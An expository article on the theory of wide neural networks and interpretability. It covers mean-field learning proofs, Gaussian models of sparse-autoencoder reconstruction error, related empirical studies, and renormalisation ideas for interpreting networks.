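The proof converts small networks into wide ones and back. To show that a small network implies a small reduced entropy, Vaintrob and Hänni clone its neurons. If the small network has $M$ neurons per layer and the wide network has $N$, each neuron in the small network becomes a group of $N/M$ neurons that behave nearly the same way. With $M=7$ and $N=7{,}000$, each group contains 1,000 copies.

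The copies in the group below have almost identical activations, so only the average weight from each group matters, and the deviations from that average cancel. Each neuron therefore has to satisfy only about $d+M+1$ conditions, instead of needing precise values for all of its 7,000 incoming weights, and its other weights can stay random. This number does not depend on $N$, and it is polynomial if $M$ is.

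In the other direction, they start from the infinitely wide network and sample a limited number of neurons. Suppose the network has one hidden layer and each neuron's contribution to the average lies between $-1$ and 1. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, a sample of about 5,200 neurons reproduces the output to within 0.1 at all $2^{30}$ inputs at once. The sample can be this small because the required number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and so linearly in $d$.

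Deeper layers are harder, because each sampled neuron used to receive signals from infinitely many neurons that the sampling removed. Vaintrob and Hänni split these signals into directions given by the eigenfunctions of the layer's kernel. They call a direction active if its eigenvalue is at least some cutoff $\lambda_0$ and lazy otherwise. The activations never exceed 1 in size, so the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, and at most $1/\lambda_0$ directions are active.

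They choose new weights for the active directions so that the sampled neurons reproduce the original signal. For the lazy directions, they replace the original signal with fresh Gaussian noise from the prior. They prove that this swap changes the expected result by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ at every input. For example, a cutoff of $\lambda_0 = 0.0001$ gives at most 10,000 active directions and a factor $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ of 0.01.

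The lazy part cannot simply be deleted, because it acts as noise that affects the layers above, even though the exact values of that noise are unimportant. For example, a neuron might output 1 if its total input exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. If the active part of its input is 0, the neuron never fires without noise, but it fires 16% of the time with Gaussian noise of variance 1.

The lazy directions have random values that the labels hardly influence, as the whole network does in the Gaussian limit. Every direction is lazy under standard scaling, but under mean-field scaling a limited number become active, and these contain what the hidden layers have learned from the labels.

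The sampled network agrees with the infinite one at every input, so the infinite network has learned a function that a small network can represent. Small networks can represent only a limited variety of functions, so polynomially many examples are enough to make training error a reliable estimate of test error for all of them. The proof uses this to show that a small reduced entropy allows learning from polynomially many examples.

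### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the number of examples needed for learning, not the computing time. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent or any other practical algorithm finds the networks their Bayesian learner would draw. A target that is easy for this learner may still be impractical to learn by ordinary training. The parity of many bits appears to be an example, because gradient descent needs a very large number of steps to learn it.

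The bounds also worsen steeply with depth because their exponents grow with the number of layers. With $d=30$, for example, a bound of $d^{3L}$ would be about 700 million for two layers and $2\times10^{44}$ for ten. Vaintrob and Hänni say that the constants are not practical. They leave finite widths larger than polynomial to a companion paper, since these require an extra assumption about how averages over neurons fluctuate. Language models helped draft parts of the paper, including some lemma statements, and Vaintrob and Hänni say they reviewed the mathematics themselves.

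Networks can also learn the same targets in different ways, which matters for interpretability. The proof constructs one small network that computes the same function as the infinite one, but a small network trained on the same data could compute that function by a different method.

### Neurons that specialise singly

In a mean-field limit, each of the $N$ neurons contributes about $1/N$ of the output and many others do nearly the same job, so no individual neuron matters. Yet interpretability researchers have found single neurons in image classifiers that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. If a network relies on one such neuron and has no near-copies of it, a distribution over interchangeable neurons wrongly describes that part of the network.

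With a bounded activation function, a single neuron needs an output weight of about $N$ to produce an output of 1 by itself, which lowers the log prior density by about $N^2/2$ nats. Sharing the output among all neurons lowers it by only a multiple of $N$, so in a wide network the prior always favours sharing. This is one reason bounded activations make the limit easier to analyse.

A ReLU neuron can produce a large output on its own if both its input and output weights are large. If both equal $\sqrt N$, it outputs 1 with a penalty of $N$ nats, compared with $0.52N$ when neurons share the output. For a label of 10, the penalties are $10N$ and $8.8N$. Sharing still has the smaller penalty in this example, but its relative advantage shrinks as the label grows, and extra width does not restore it.

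Theories that track only a few averages can also miss smaller effects. Helias and colleagues note that ignoring fluctuations in the kernel's scale sometimes causes sizable errors in the predicted output statistics. They also mention phase transitions in which a network suddenly specialises to its data once it has enough examples.

A simple way to check for specialised neurons is to delete neurons one at a time. In a layer of 1,000 neurons that contribute equally to the output, removing one should change the output by about 0.1%. If removing one neuron destroys a whole ability, a mean-field description does not capture the mechanism behind it.

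## Using a Gaussian model for what an interpretation leaves out

Interpretations of trained networks are incomplete, and researchers usually report only how large the unexplained part is. In his reply to a reader of *Renormalization Redux*, Vaintrob suggests modelling that part too. At a minimum, he writes, we should treat the difference between a network and its interpretation as near-Gaussian, and so assume it has no regularity beyond correlations. This can work even if the network as a whole is not near-Gaussian. Vaintrob expects that once an interpretation captures everything that lets the network generalise, the finest remaining detail will be near-Gaussian.

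### Turning the proposal into a test

Sparse autoencoders are a convenient place to try this, because they produce an explicit reconstruction of a network's activations. At a given layer, a language model represents each token by a vector $h$ of activations. The autoencoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $s_k$, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. It then rebuilds an approximation from the few that are not:

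$$\hat h=b+\sum_k s_k\,w_k .$$

Training sets the directions $w_k$ and the constant vector $b$. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something recognisable, such as mentions of a city. The remainder is $r=h-\hat h$.

Vaintrob did not spell out a procedure, but a simple one has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large sample of text and record $r$ at every token.
2. Compute the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix of $r$.
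3. On new text, replace $h$ by $\hat h+g$, where $g$ is a fresh Gaussian sample with that mean and covariance, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Measure how much the network's loss rises above its normal value.

Since $g$ ignores the text, this version is stricter than Vaintrob's wording. "No regularity beyond correlations" still allows the remainder to be correlated with the reconstruction. We can include that correlation by replacing $r$ with

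$$m+B\big(\hat h-\mathbb E[\hat h]\big)+g',\qquad B=\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat h)^{-1},$$

where $g'$ is Gaussian with the covariance that the linear prediction leaves unexplained. The prediction has to start from $\hat h$. If it started from $h$, it would bring back information that the interpretation lacks.

Another useful comparison replaces $r$ with the remainder from a randomly chosen token. This keeps every cumulant of the remainder but breaks its connection to the text. The losses below are invented, for three imaginary networks whose remainders are equally large:

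| What replaces the remainder | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal network) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Its mean | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Gaussian sample | 2.03 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Linear prediction plus Gaussian sample | 2.03 | 2.04 | 2.48 |
| Remainder from another token | 2.03 | 2.50 | 2.34 |

The usual report would give the first two rows, which are the same for all three networks.

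In network A, the remainder matters only as noise of the right size. Such noise can lower the loss, possibly because later layers depend on it. For example, many language models rescale each activation vector to a standard length. If the remainder makes up 20% of the squared length, removing it causes the rescaling to enlarge everything else by 12%.

In network B, the remainder carries information that the later layers use, but a linear function of the reconstruction can recover nearly all of it. This would happen if the autoencoder always produced vectors that were 10% too short. The Gaussian model works here once it includes the correlation between the remainder and the reconstruction.

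The proposal fails for network C because a Gaussian sample does more harm than a real remainder from the wrong token, so the network is sensitive to higher-order statistics. This could happen if the autoencoder has no latent for some feature. Suppose the missing feature is active on 1% of tokens with strength 10. Along its direction, the remainder has mean 0.1, variance 0.99 and a fourth cumulant of about 93. A Gaussian sample with the same mean and variance disturbs every token slightly and practically never reaches 10.

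The Gaussian in this test is over tokens, not over random weights as in wide-network theory. Passing the test would therefore show that the later layers don't need the details of the remainder, but it wouldn't show that the circuits producing the remainder were trained in the lazy regime.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Larger autoencoders leave smaller remainders, but the error seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied these remainders in three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activation vectors and tested them on the rest.

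In most layers, a linear function of the activations $h$ explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the remainder $r$. It explained less in the first and last few layers. This is evidence against modeling the remainder with any single Gaussian. If $r$ has mean zero, the covariance between an activation and $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is a third-order statistic, so it would be zero if $h$ and $r$ were jointly Gaussian. A nonzero mean would make some of the length predictable, but all of the predictability would then have to come from that mean. A Gaussian whose scale depends on the text could fit better, but that dependence is a regularity that correlations don't capture.

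Engels and colleagues also predicted the remainder from the activations, and a linear function explained 15% to 72% of its variance. A Gaussian model can include this relation, which depends only on means and covariances, but not if it draws the remainder independently of the text. The linearly predictable part of the remainder shrank as autoencoders grew, so some of it probably consists of features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the part that was not linearly predictable stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew at a fixed level of sparsity.

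The nonlinear part looks more like the unstructured remainder that Vaintrob has in mind. A second autoencoder trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret, though these differences are modest. Engels and colleagues also imitated the overall pattern by adding Gaussian noise to artificial activations and to their reconstructions. The measurements are therefore compatible with a Gaussian component, but they do not establish that there is one, because the same analysis would classify other dense or nonlinear structure the same way.

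The experiment closest to the proposed test added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part does affect the loss. But the experiment put back the real values, so it can't show whether the network needed those values or just noise of the right size. Testing that would require a run with Gaussian samples.

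Earlier work that Engels and colleagues review gives the proposal some support. In 2024, Gurnee found that replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the loss more than random perturbations of the same size. Follow-up studies found that this gap disappeared when the random perturbation pointed along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Such differences have twice the covariance of the activations. A baseline with realistic covariances can therefore lead to a different conclusion from one that matches only the size. But these differences also retain some higher-order structure, so the studies do not show that covariance alone is enough.

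### Autoencoders on random networks

Splitting a network into an interpretation and a Gaussian remainder is most useful if the interpretation contains what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that the usual automated interpretability scores cannot show whether it does (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation for each sampled latent, then used that explanation to judge where in a text the latent was active.

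For the largest model, the explanations scored about equally well whether the weights were trained or random. Scores fell to near chance in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the input vector for every token with fresh Gaussian noise. Much of the apparent interpretability must therefore come from structure in the text, which even a random network passes on.

An autoencoder can score highly without capturing learned computation, so some of that computation may be in the remainder. However, latents in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in random networks continued to respond to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

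The Gaussian control was the hardest to reconstruct in many of their comparisons. They suggest this is because Gaussian vectors have so little structure. If so, an autoencoder would tend to leave any Gaussian component of the activations in the remainder, as Vaintrob's proposal requires, but it could leave other things there too.

### Renormalisation as a tool for interpretation

Vaintrob hopes more broadly to describe a network as a few distinct mechanisms on top of a statistical background. He compares this to a metal with impurities. Physicists can model the regular metal as a background, treat the nearest few impurities individually and average over the distant ones. In a network, the nearby impurities would be the few circuits that matter for a particular behaviour, and all the other circuits would form the background.

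The averaging is a form of renormalisation, which Greenspan and colleagues describe as removing fine detail in steps and rescaling after each step to keep the large-scale measurements correct. In the simplest example, we add $n$ independent copies of a variable with mean zero and divide the sum by $\sqrt n$. This keeps the variance the same and multiplies the cumulant of order $k$ by $n^{1-k/2}$. With $n=2$, the third cumulant falls by 29% and the fourth by half. Physicists call quantities that shrink in this way irrelevant.

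Because of this shrinking, we can expect the remainder to be close to Gaussian when many independent missing features contribute about equally to it. If 100 independent features like the one above contribute equally to the same direction, the fourth cumulant of their sum, rescaled to variance 1, is about 0.95 instead of 95. With 10,000 features, it is about 0.01.

Averaging does not remove fluctuations that the features share. Suppose the remainder's variance is 0.5 on easy text and 1.5 on difficult text, and each makes up half of the data. The fourth cumulant is then at least about 0.75, no matter how many features contribute. The predictable lengths that Engels and colleagues measured are a sign of such shared fluctuations.

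Greenspan and colleagues use the framework of renormalisation to ask which details an interpretation can safely ignore at a chosen resolution, without claiming that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. Sparse autoencoders already have something like an adjustable resolution, since a single latent for "scientist" in a small autoencoder can split into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the resolution of an interpretation should match the finest structure the network has learned. The open problems they list include finding that resolution and deciding which parts of a network count as close together.

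### Removing parameters and adding cumulants

One way to decide what to ignore is to measure how strongly each parameter affects the network's predictions. *Bayesian Renormalization* (2023) uses the Fisher information matrix for this. For a network with outputs $f(x_\mu)$ and Gaussian label noise of variance $s^2$, the matrix is

$$\mathcal I_{pq}=\frac1{s^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\frac{\partial f(x_\mu)}{\partial w_p}\frac{\partial f(x_\mu)}{\partial w_q}.$$

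The nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix are those of the NTK matrix divided by the noise variance $s^2$. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones sloppy. If one example contributes 100 to the eigenvalue in a stiff direction and 0.01 in a sloppy one, 10,000 examples determine the two parameters to within about 0.001 and 0.1. With only 100 examples, the uncertainties grow to 0.01 and 1. The sloppiest parameters therefore become poorly determined first as data are discarded, and the method removes parameters from sloppiest to stiffest.

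Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2024) recount in *NCoder* that this procedure removed most of an autoencoder's parameters without affecting its performance. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024) found a similar pattern in very wide networks. Their performance hardly changed until the procedure began to remove stiff parameters, then deteriorated significantly. These results show that a network can do without many of its parameters, which is useful for compressing an interpretation, but they do not test whether the discarded part behaves like Gaussian noise.

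*NCoder* coarse-grains the data. Berman and colleagues trained one network to estimate the cumulants of a batch of 16 MNIST images of the same digit, and another to generate images from those cumulants. A separate classifier recognised the digit in 3% of images generated from means alone, 72% when the generator also had covariances, and 100% when it had a selection of third cumulants too. The classifier's accuracy on the original images was 99%.

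The rise from 72% to 100% suggests that third-order statistics help to produce recognisable digits, but it doesn't cleanly measure the information they contain, because the form in which the generator receives the statistics evidently matters too. Berman and colleagues repeated the experiment with moments, which are average products without the lower-order parts subtracted. Means and covariances determine the first two moments, yet accuracy with those moments was only 53%.

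The method failed on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Even with third cumulants, the classifier could not consistently recognise the generated images. Berman and colleagues conclude that these images probably require higher-order statistics. But they had also reduced the share of eligible third cumulants from 1.7% to 0.1% to keep the calculation manageable, so the generator may have had too few of them. Either way, the failure is consistent with Greenspan and Vaintrob's doubt that the MNIST results will extend to tasks that require feature learning.

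### Circuits in different regimes

Vaintrob and Hänni proved that mean-field networks of infinite width can learn what polynomial-size networks learn. Vaintrob went on to conjecture in 2026 that large finite networks are collections of small, simple circuits, each using so little of the network that the width is effectively infinite for it. Some of these circuits would change their features, as mean-field theory predicts, while others would stay in the Gaussian regime.

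The circuits would not be fully independent, because they compete for shared resources such as the total size of the weights. Vaintrob suggests that this competition acts as extra regularisation, so each circuit in a network with standard scaling could behave as if it had mean-field scaling. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If $M$ circuits equally share a fixed total of squared output weights, each circuit's output weights are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M$. When $M$ is close to the width $N$, the factor $1/\sqrt N$ of standard scaling becomes $1/N$, as in mean-field scaling.

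The best evidence so far comes from small tasks. Vaintrob notes that narrow networks trained by gradient descent and infinitely wide mean-field networks learn the same Fourier mechanism for modular addition. This does not show how a language model divides into circuits, and he does not expect the theory to be complete. Circuits that depend on a few specialised neurons would need a separate theory.

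He also calls the division into mean-field and Gaussian behaviour a false dichotomy, because the two can interact so strongly that we have to analyse them together. In that case, the remainder would depend on the mechanisms the interpretation subtracted, and replacing it with an independent Gaussian sample would probably raise the loss.
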